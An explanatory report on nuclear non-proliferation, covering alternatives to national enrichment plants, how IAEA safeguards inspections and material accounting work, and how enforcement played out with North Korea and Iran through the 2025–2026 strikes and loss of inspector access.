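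South Korea's civil case is far stronger than Saudi Arabia's. It has more than the 20 reactors that make enrichment economic, and it has accepted the Additional Protocol for more than two decades. But on the same scaling as before, a plant large enough for 26 reactors would have a breakout time of hours. Polls consistently find that about seven in ten South Koreans favour nuclear weapons. Jun Bong-geun, president of the Korean Nuclear Policy Society, thinks this support makes Washington fear that the country could turn to weapons at any moment.

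Countryman advises Seoul to pass a law making non-civilian nuclear research a crime. Such a law would be a stronger commitment than a political statement, but it would need an exception for submarine reactors, which are non-civilian by definition.

### Alternatives to a national plant

A "black box" plant, like the one reportedly planned for Saudi Arabia, keeps the technology secret from its host. Urenco has supplied centrifuge plants to France and the United States on this basis, and Russia has supplied China. All three hosts already had nuclear weapons, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a host that wanted a first bomb would act. The Arms Control Association points out that information could leak during the joint study, or when the Saudi regulator or the IAEA needed to know about the plant. Even if the technology stayed secret, the host government could seize the plant and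 try to run machines that it could not have built.

Multinational ownership makes a seizure harder to justify and gives several governments a say in what the plant produces. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* argues that somebody must control an enrichment plant as well as monitor it. Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up by treaty in 1970, has succeeded commercially for decades. Its history also shows the danger of sharing the technology, because A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan.

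Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, did not share its technology with its foreign shareholders. Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in the 1970s, quarrelled with France over its money and uranium after the 1979 revolution, and later cited the experience as a reason to enrich at home. Russia's international centre at Angarsk, founded in 2007, likewise offers foreign partners a share and a guaranteed supply but no technology. This arrangement may satisfy a government that wants fuel, but not one that wants enrichment skills or the option of building a weapon.

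Fuel banks are meant to reassure states that fear a supplier will cut off their fuel for political reasons. The IAEA opened one in Kazakhstan in 2019 with about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which a state can buy if its normal supply fails and its safeguards record is good. No state drew on it in its first five years. An emergency reserve can be useful even if no state needs it, and most countries with reactors already buy fuel commercially without trouble. But the bank did not persuade Saudi Arabia or South Korea to stop asking for enrichment. Chung Bum-jin, a professor of nuclear engineering in Seoul, says that countries treat nuclear technology as a matter of national prestige, which a guaranteed fuel supply cannot provide.

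Leasing goes further than a fuel bank because the supplier also takes back the spent fuel, so the customer does not build up a stock of plutonium. Russia agreed to do this for Iran's Bushehr power station in 2005. The agreement covered the plutonium in Bushehr's fuel, but Iran went on enriching uranium at other sites. Few suppliers are willing to accept another country's radioactive waste. Leasing works best for states that want electricity and are content to depend on a supplier, but these are also the states least likely to ask for an enrichment plant.

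## How do inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use?

Most states with a nuclear industry keep their own material and run their own plants, so other governments depend on IAEA inspectors to tell them if any material goes missing. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the inspectors' rights come from a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a standard text (INFCIRC/153) and covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Inspectors look for diversion, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the removal of material from those activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The agency therefore does not have to prove what a state intended to do with missing plutonium.

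### One inspection cycle

A state that decides to build a factory to turn enriched uranium into fuel for power stations should immediately send the IAEA preliminary information. Later it completes a questionnaire on the factory's layout, the material it will handle and the operator's accounting methods. Inspectors check the answers and compare them with the building. They also list the equipment the factory cannot run without, which helps them notice later changes in what the factory can do. The agency uses the design to divide the factory into "material balance areas", each with its own account, and to choose where inspectors will measure material.

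Once the factory is running, the operator keeps a ledger of every batch that arrives or leaves, and separate operating records that show, for example, how it calibrated its instruments. The state reports the ledger entries to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the ledger with the operating records and the state's reports, so anyone who falsifies one document has to make the others match.

About once a year the operator takes stock of everything in the factory, and inspectors arrive at the same time or soon afterwards to verify the result. They cannot measure every container, so they sort the containers into groups with similar contents and measure a random sample from each group. They do this by weighing the containers, detecting radiation from outside them or sending a little of the material to a laboratory. For example, if someone has emptied 10 containers out of 100, inspectors who measure 20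 of them have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is empty. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary defines a "high" probability of detection as 90 per cent and a "low" one as 20 per cent.

Between these annual checks, inspectors rely partly on seals and cameras. A seal on a storage container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records movements in a storage area or at a doorway. Neither measures how much material is present, but if the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, inspectors can usually trust the last measurement. If a seal is broken, they may have to measure the contents again.

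When the records, measurements and seals do not agree, inspectors ask for an explanation. Many discrepancies have innocent causes. The 2001 glossary classes a discrepancy as a possible "anomaly" if it involves at least one significant quantity, roughly a weapon's worth of material. Refusing inspectors access or tampering with their equipment can also count as an anomaly. The agency then evaluates the evidence for the state as a whole and reports its conclusion once a year.

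### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors plan their work around how much material could be enough for a weapon and how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. The glossary calls material "direct-use" if a state could put it into a weapon without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the glossary's 2022 edition, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

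| Class of material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into metal weapon parts | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use: separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use: plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
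| Indirect-use: uranium below 20 per cent, thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 75 kilograms of uranium-235 is the amount in about 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, or in roughly 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The significant quantities allow for unavoidable processing losses, so they are larger than the amount that would end up in a device.

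The conversion times assume that the state already has the plants it needs, has tested the processes and has made the non-nuclear parts. They leave out transport and final assembly. The agency uses these pessimistic assumptions when it has not ruled out secret activities in a state.

Even so, the one-month detection goal is lenient. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the next one.

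The IAEA may allow itself longer than the goals in the table where it has already concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. It has also moved towards a separate plan for each state, based on six factors that include the state's fuel cycle and its record of cooperation. The goals are therefore a guide to how urgently the IAEA treats each class of material, and inspectors do not follow them as a fixed timetable everywhere.

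### Material accounting and its error

The basic check on a plant's ledger is an equation:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is what the plant should contain according to its books, and the closing stock is what the operator finds. At an ordinary power reactor, the difference should be zero, because fuel assemblies are separate objects that inspectors can count and identify. (Accounting for AI chips would start with the same advantage.) A factory that handles powder, liquid or gas will rarely get exactly zero, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has a small error. The result can be negative, which means the operator has found more than the books show.

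Suppose the fuel factory starts the year with 50 tonnes of uranium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should have 60 tonnes left, but the operator measures 59.8, so 0.2 tonnes are unaccounted for. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3 per cent for this type of plant, or 0.6 tonnes on the 200 tonnes it handled, so the shortfall is within the expected range. If the uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, even 0.6 tonnes contains only 24 kilograms of uranium-235, about a third of a significant quantity.

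Plutonium is much harder to account for at this scale. The expected uncertainty at a reprocessing plant is 1 per cent, so a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has an uncertainty of about 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

This does not mean that 80 kilograms could disappear with no chance of discovery. The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results would scatter if nothing were missing. The agency usually accepts a false alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, inspectors at this plant should then raise an alarm only when more than about 130 kilograms are unaccounted for. With that threshold:

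- If nobody has taken anything, there is a 5 per cent chance of an alarm.
- If someone has taken 8 kilograms, the chance rises only to about 6 per cent.
- For a 90 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be about 234 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities.

So the annual account is almost useless for detecting the loss of enough plutonium for one weapon. The uncertainty is smaller at smaller plants, but still serious. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is planned to separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal 2030. An error of 1 per cent would make the uncertainty 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities. The agency set the 1 per cent figure in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better, but halving the error at the 8-tonne plant would still leave an uncertainty of five significant quantities.

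### Shorter accounts, cameras and process monitoring

One remedy is to draw up the account more often. In a month, the 8-tonne plant separates about 670 kilograms, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kilograms, just under one significant quantity. If someone took 8 kilograms in a single month, the chance of an alarm would rise from 6 per cent to about 33 per cent.

That calculation is optimistic, because the operator cannot empty the plant every month and would have to estimate what is still in the equipment. More accounts also bring more false alarms. If each month carried a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest operator would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Inspectors could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then miss more real losses.

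Shorter accounting periods help much less against slow diversion. Eight kilograms over a year is only about 0.7 kilograms a month, a tenth of the monthly uncertainty. Inspectors can add the monthly results together to look for a trend, but how well this works depends on the source of the errors. If the errors are independent from month to month, many cancel out, and the uncertainty for the year falls to about 23 kilograms. If the same badly calibrated instrument causes all of them, they accumulate and the uncertainty is still 80 kilograms.

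Inspectors therefore add evidence that does not depend on weighing the plutonium precisely. In process monitoring, instruments track levels and flows inside the plant, and inspectors compare the readings with what the operator has declared. An unexplained transfer is suspicious even if nobody can say exactly how much material moved. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors cover the ways out of the plant, because a thief or a government has to move the plutonium through one of them even if the accounts show no loss.

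This combination is much stronger than accounting alone, but its strength is hard to quantify. According to the 2001 glossary, the agency can quantify the probability of detection for accounting. Nobody can do the same for the chance that a government has a route for removing material that inspectors do not know about, or that it can deceive an instrument. At a large reprocessing plant, confidence that 8 kilograms are not missing therefore depends on knowing the building's layout accurately and on equipment that nobody has tampered with. Both are easier to achieve if inspectors are involved from the design stage, before radiation makes parts of the plant inaccessible.

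### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Better accounting of Iraq's declared nuclear material would not have exposed its weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre and reported nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

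Inspectors can check that a state's list of nuclear material is correct by confirming that every item on it is present, but this does not show whether the list is complete. A secret plant that runs on undeclared uranium, for example, causes no discrepancy in the accounts at declared plants. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on whether the list was correct.

The weakness was mainly practical. INFCIRC/153 already covered all the material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but routine inspectors went to agreed points in declared plants, and the agency received little information about anything else. It could ask for a special inspection elsewhere only if it had a reason to be suspicious, and in 1983 American intelligence had missed the programme too.

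Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide their history of safeguards at 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 in response to discoveries of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and elsewhere. Existing agreements allowed some of the programme's measures, but the rest needed new legal authority. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model text for that authority, the Additional Protocol.

### What the Additional Protocol added

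A state that accepts the Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA about more than its stocks of nuclear material. Ordinary safeguards procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The protocol extends reporting to uranium mines, the plants that process their ore, and certain waste on which safeguards have ended. It also covers activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

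These declarations are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with each other and with outside information. If a country's mines produce more uranium than its declared plants receive, or if a factory makes centrifuge parts for no known customer, the agency can ask specifically about that. A government can still lie, but it has to keep the lie consistent across mines, factories, imports and laboratories.

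The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside routine inspections. They can look for undeclared work in other buildings at a nuclear site, or go to another location to resolve an inconsistency. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already visiting. The agency can use this access only on grounds that the protocol recognises, and the state may protect commercial or military secrets during the visit.

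Environmental sampling gives these visits much of their value. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. A plant that has only enriched uranium to 5 per cent should not contain particles enriched well above that level, and removing every trace is difficult. Inspectors must still interpret a positive result, because imported second-hand equipment can bring particles with it.

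According to the 2001 glossary, existing agreements allow environmental sampling at places that inspectors already visit, although the protocol often gets the credit for it. The protocol greatly increased the number of places where inspectors can take samples. In Iraq, sampling at the declared reactor might have given inspectors a clue, but they would have needed wider access to follow it up.

### Declared material and all material

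The IAEA's annual conclusion about a state depends on how much the agency can check. It may conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, or it may draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material did. For the broader conclusion, the agency needs both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol with the state. It must also have found no sign of diversion, undeclared production at declared plants, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

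The table shows the 2025 results, which Elbalad News, an Arabic-language outlet, reported in 2026 from the agency's annual statement. The figures for Iran and for India, Israel and Pakistan come from subtracting the other groups from the totals.

| Group of states | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
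| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated "small quantities protocol" | 11 | No conclusion |
| Iran | 1 | Reported separately |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, with agreements for particular items | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
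| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as their agreements allow |

The IAEA therefore reached the broader conclusion for only about two-fifths of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. The rest are not under suspicion as a group, since many have hardly any nuclear material and the agency is still evaluating others. Eleven states have outdated small quantities protocols, which suspend much of the normal reporting and inspection for states with little material and leave the agency too little information for a credible conclusion. Iran is a far more serious case, because inspectors have lost access to most of its declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

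Progress has slowed. In 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. By 30 June 2025, it counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force, 138 of which had comprehensive agreements. Some of the states that have not accepted the protocol are especially important because Brazil has its own enrichment plants and Saudi Arabia may acquire one.

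### The scale of the work

In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, covering more than 1,400 nuclear plants and other places that hold material. That is an average of about two per location, although inspectors spend far more time at a large reprocessing plant than at a hospital with a little uranium. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. (Xinhua counts 191 states where the annual statement counts 190. The larger number probably includes North Korea, where the agency has an agreement on paper but no inspectors.)

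The agency's staff and budget are small for this task. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the number of inspectors at about 800, which probably includes many analysts and technicians who seldom visit a plant. The United States and China are together due to pay 45 per cent of the agency's annual budget, and both have been paying late. The article appears to value their combined share at roughly $250 million, which would make the whole budget about $550 million. The budget also has to pay for nuclear safety, medicine and help for developing countries.

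In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. When money is short, inspectors have to measure fewer items, visit less often or wait longer for laboratory results. Each of these lowers the chance of detecting a diversion in time. The largest contributors can therefore weaken inspections by withholding payments, without changing any treaty.

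### Intentions, capability and warning time

Even a well-funded inspectorate cannot tell what a government intends. To plan its work, the IAEA maps the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon. The glossary specifies that this analysis does not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them. This protects the agency from accusations of political bias, but it also means a hedging state can receive the broader conclusion, as long as its material stays in peaceful activities and it hides nothing it has to declare. The conclusion covers the past year and is not a forecast.

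Inspectors also cannot stop a state from acquiring the capability to make a weapon. If a government declares a second enrichment hall, the inspectors add it to their plans and work out how to monitor it, but they have no power to ask whether the country needs it. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for Japan while Japan owned more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium. It could do so because safeguards check where the plutonium is, and Japan has declared it.

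Safeguards give governments some warning, but they cannot guarantee enough time to respond. This is clearest for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA puts it in the least urgent class, with a detection goal of one year, because it estimates that a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn the uranium into weapon parts. Yet Carlson estimates that a plant as large as Iran once wanted might need only two days to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Inspectors would have to check such a plant much more often, as the IAEA's state-by-state approach allows, but even immediate detection would leave other governments very little time to act.

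## What happens when safeguards find a breach or lose access?

The IAEA has little power over a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. It can withdraw technical help and suspend the state's membership privileges, but only the UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon more than a decade after inspectors caught it cheating. Israel and the United States turned to air strikes in Iran, and inspectors no longer know how much enriched uranium the country has or where it is.

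### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The agency's statute sets out the procedure:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states.
2. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply, and calls on it to put matters right.
3. The Board reports the failure to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
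4. The Security Council decides what to do, which may be nothing.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may also go to the Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. A state therefore cannot rule out referral simply by withholding the evidence inspectors need to prove diversion.

The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but the Board's members are governments and they use their discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but never formally found South Korea in non-compliance, so the duty to report did not apply.

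### North Korea: early detection, late enforcement

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

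The Board acted quickly, finding North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reporting it to the Security Council. In May the Council merely called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal, and even then China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they needed to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced.

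A deal with the United States achieved more than the Security Council had. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, with inspectors watching, in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, claiming that only one day of its earlier notice period remained.

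The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council took no action. It imposed nuclear sanctions only after North Korea tested a device in October 2006. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. Governments had 13 years' warning before the first test, much longer than any breakout estimate. They did not use that time, mainly because China opposed sanctions and a war would have put Seoul under artillery fire.

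### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak, neither of which Iran had declared. The IAEA then established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for nearly two decades. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited five months to report it to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions, most of which imposed or tightened sanctions, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

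The deal of July 2015 was between Iran and the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits that the NPT does not impose:

- For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and not at all at its underground plant at Fordow.
- For 15 years it would keep no more than about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium (300 kilograms of the gas that centrifuges use).
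- For 10 years it would enrich with only about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges, which kept breakout time at about 12 months.
- It would apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mills for 20 to 25 years.

The negotiators also made sure that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. Under the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Council ended its earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. But if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so this "snapback" favoured whoever wanted sanctions.

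President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated uranium at that level. By June 2025 Iran had almost 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium of all grades, nearly 50 times the deal's limit.

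### The strikes, and the inspections that stopped

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain (Al-Monitor, 2026). Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

Inspectors partly recovered their access that autumn and then lost it again.

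| Period | What happened | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|---|
| Until 12 June 2025 | Iran was enriching to 60 per cent | Declared nuclear plants, but not centrifuge workshops |
| From 13 June 2025 | Strikes, then an Iranian law suspending cooperation | Nowhere at first, then Bushehr power station |
| September to November 2025 | Agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections | Many undamaged sites, but no damaged ones |
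| From 28 February 2026 | Second war | Nowhere at first, then Bushehr in June and September |

The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. Britain, France and Germany had already started the snapback, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Iran then said it would suspend the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 20 November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day. Bushehr remained open to inspectors partly because of Russia, its fuel supplier. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that Russia insisted on the 2025 visits under its own nuclear agreement with Iran.

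Press reports differ on whether the second war hit nuclear sites again. Arab News carried a news agency report that "nuclear facilities have also been hit", while other coverage mentions only the strikes of 2025. The IAEA's report of June 2026 largely settles the matter, showing that nuclear sites were hit again. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, to other buildings there that had no nuclear role, and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak, which the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility, was severely damaged. The IAEA reported no new damage to a reactor or an enrichment hall, but it could not check on the ground.

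### What the agency no longer knows

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the first strikes began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' past output, although the full amount is often called the last verified stock. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further.

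Since then the agency has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. It lost this for Iran's centrifuges in February 2021, when Iran closed the workshops to inspectors, and for the uranium at the damaged sites in June 2025. By early December 2026 the agency had not seen that uranium for almost 18 months, although its usual goal is to detect any diversion within one month. (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* says the highly enriched uranium has gone unverified for more than five years, which cannot be right.)

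Letting inspectors back in would not fully repair this. If they found only 400 of the 441 kilograms, they could not tell from the accounts whether the missing 41 were under rubble, had leaked from a broken container, or were at a secret plant. They would also want to know whether Iran had enough spare centrifuges for such a plant, but the centrifuge record has a gap of more than five years.

None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted anything. In its November report, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", and Libnanews (2026) also distinguishes this uncertainty from evidence of diversion. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the highly enriched uranium is intact, and it may still be where Iran stored it. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had kept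 some of it. Iran could have been moving the uranium or protecting the tunnels against another attack.

The distinction matters a great deal for anyone considering war over the uranium, but less for Iran's legal position, because the safeguards agreement requires Iran to report and give access whether or not anyone suspects it of diversion.

### The plant that nobody has inspected

Iran has declared four enrichment plants, and inspectors have never seen the one at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked before they could. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran wrote in February 2026 that the plant had also been "subjected to" military attacks, but nobody can confirm this without knowing where it is. The agency offered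 to start by examining the design documents at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, but Iran did not take up the offer.

In 2021 Iran also stopped giving the IAEA immediate notice of new plants. Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that withholds this notice. It prefers an older rule, which normally lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive. The IAEA says Iran had no right to go back to that rule.

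Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the confidential report that the agency sent to its members on 13 November. The agency is right to worry, because the Isfahan plant, if it survived, may be the only one left that could enrich Iran's uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the country's other enrichment plants. A plant for this last step could be small, since most of the enrichment work is already done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent.

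### Stonewalling or self-defence?

Western governments blame Iran for the impasse. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. The four had argued in September, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or nuclear-safety reason prevents inspectors from visiting the damaged plants, that inspectors could return at short notice, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

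Iran says nobody can expect normal inspections from a country under attack. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), its ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna warned on 18 November that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while refusing to condemn the strikes.

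Part of Iran's case is weak. A foreign ministry spokesman claimed in September that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)), but the Board made its finding the day before the first attack. Iran's demand that the attacks be condemned has no basis in the safeguards agreement. Grossi has in any case said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, and has reminded the Board of resolutions that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. Iran has also shut inspectors out of research reactors and laboratories that the 2025 strikes did not hit and whose locations are publicly known.

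The targeting argument is harder to dismiss. The agency most wants to know where the highly enriched uranium and the Isfahan plant are, and an attacker would most want to know the same things. Even if every inspector kept the secret, the agency has to report to a Board on which the United States sits. The war was also still going on. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American forces struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, the day before Grossi asked the Board to support a return of inspectors. The Western statement about technical and nuclear safety does not address this danger.

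Grossi proposes "gradual, technical steps", which could presumably start with undamaged sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister first wants a permanent end to the war and acceptance of Iran's terms, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Those terms include an end to the American naval blockade, reparations and the release of frozen assets, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. The IAEA cannot grant any of them.

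### Back to the Security Council

The Board took 15 months to complete the procedure it had begun in June 2025. According to a statement published by the UK government (2026), reporting non-compliance is mandatory, but the Board repeatedly deferred it to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

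The Council had little left to threaten because the old sanctions had returned a year earlier and Russia and China can veto new ones. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. When the Council met in late October, Russia and China opposed putting the subject on the agenda. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, and they lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Grossi told the meeting that his inspectors had been available for many months to return.

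The dispute also helped prevent agreement on a final document at the NPT's 2026 Review Conference, which ended in New York on 22 May. These conferences meet roughly every five years to assess how the treaty is working. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said that several parts of the text were in dispute, but that a very important reason for the failure was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities was no longer in the draft.

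The sentence closely resembles what Iran accepted in Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it singled out Iran, and "never" goes further than a treaty that allows its members to withdraw.

The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. Viet called the third failure disastrous. That may be too strong, since the treaty and every safeguards agreement remain in force without a final document, but the parties have not agreed on one for 16 years.

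### What force achieved and what it cost

The strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the 2025 campaign had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants concerned (Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025)). In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. The bombing may have stopped enrichment, at least at the plants inspectors knew about, sixteen years after the last of the six UN resolutions ordering Iran to stop.

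But large plants matter less to a state that already has uranium at 60 per cent, and the strikes seem to have left most of that uranium intact. Diplomacy had dealt with Iran's enriched uranium better. Under the 2015 deal Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors verified what remained. The deal's limits would have started to expire after ten years, so it too only gained time, but other governments knew how much time they had. Since the strikes they have had to guess, because Iran may be years from a weapon if it has no working centrifuges and much closer if it has a small secret plant.

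Iran shares responsibility with the attackers for the loss of monitoring. It had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors and stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years before the attacks, and it chose to keep inspectors out once they were ready to return. But inspectors were measuring its highly enriched uranium until the attacks, which also forced the cancellation of the visit to Isfahan.

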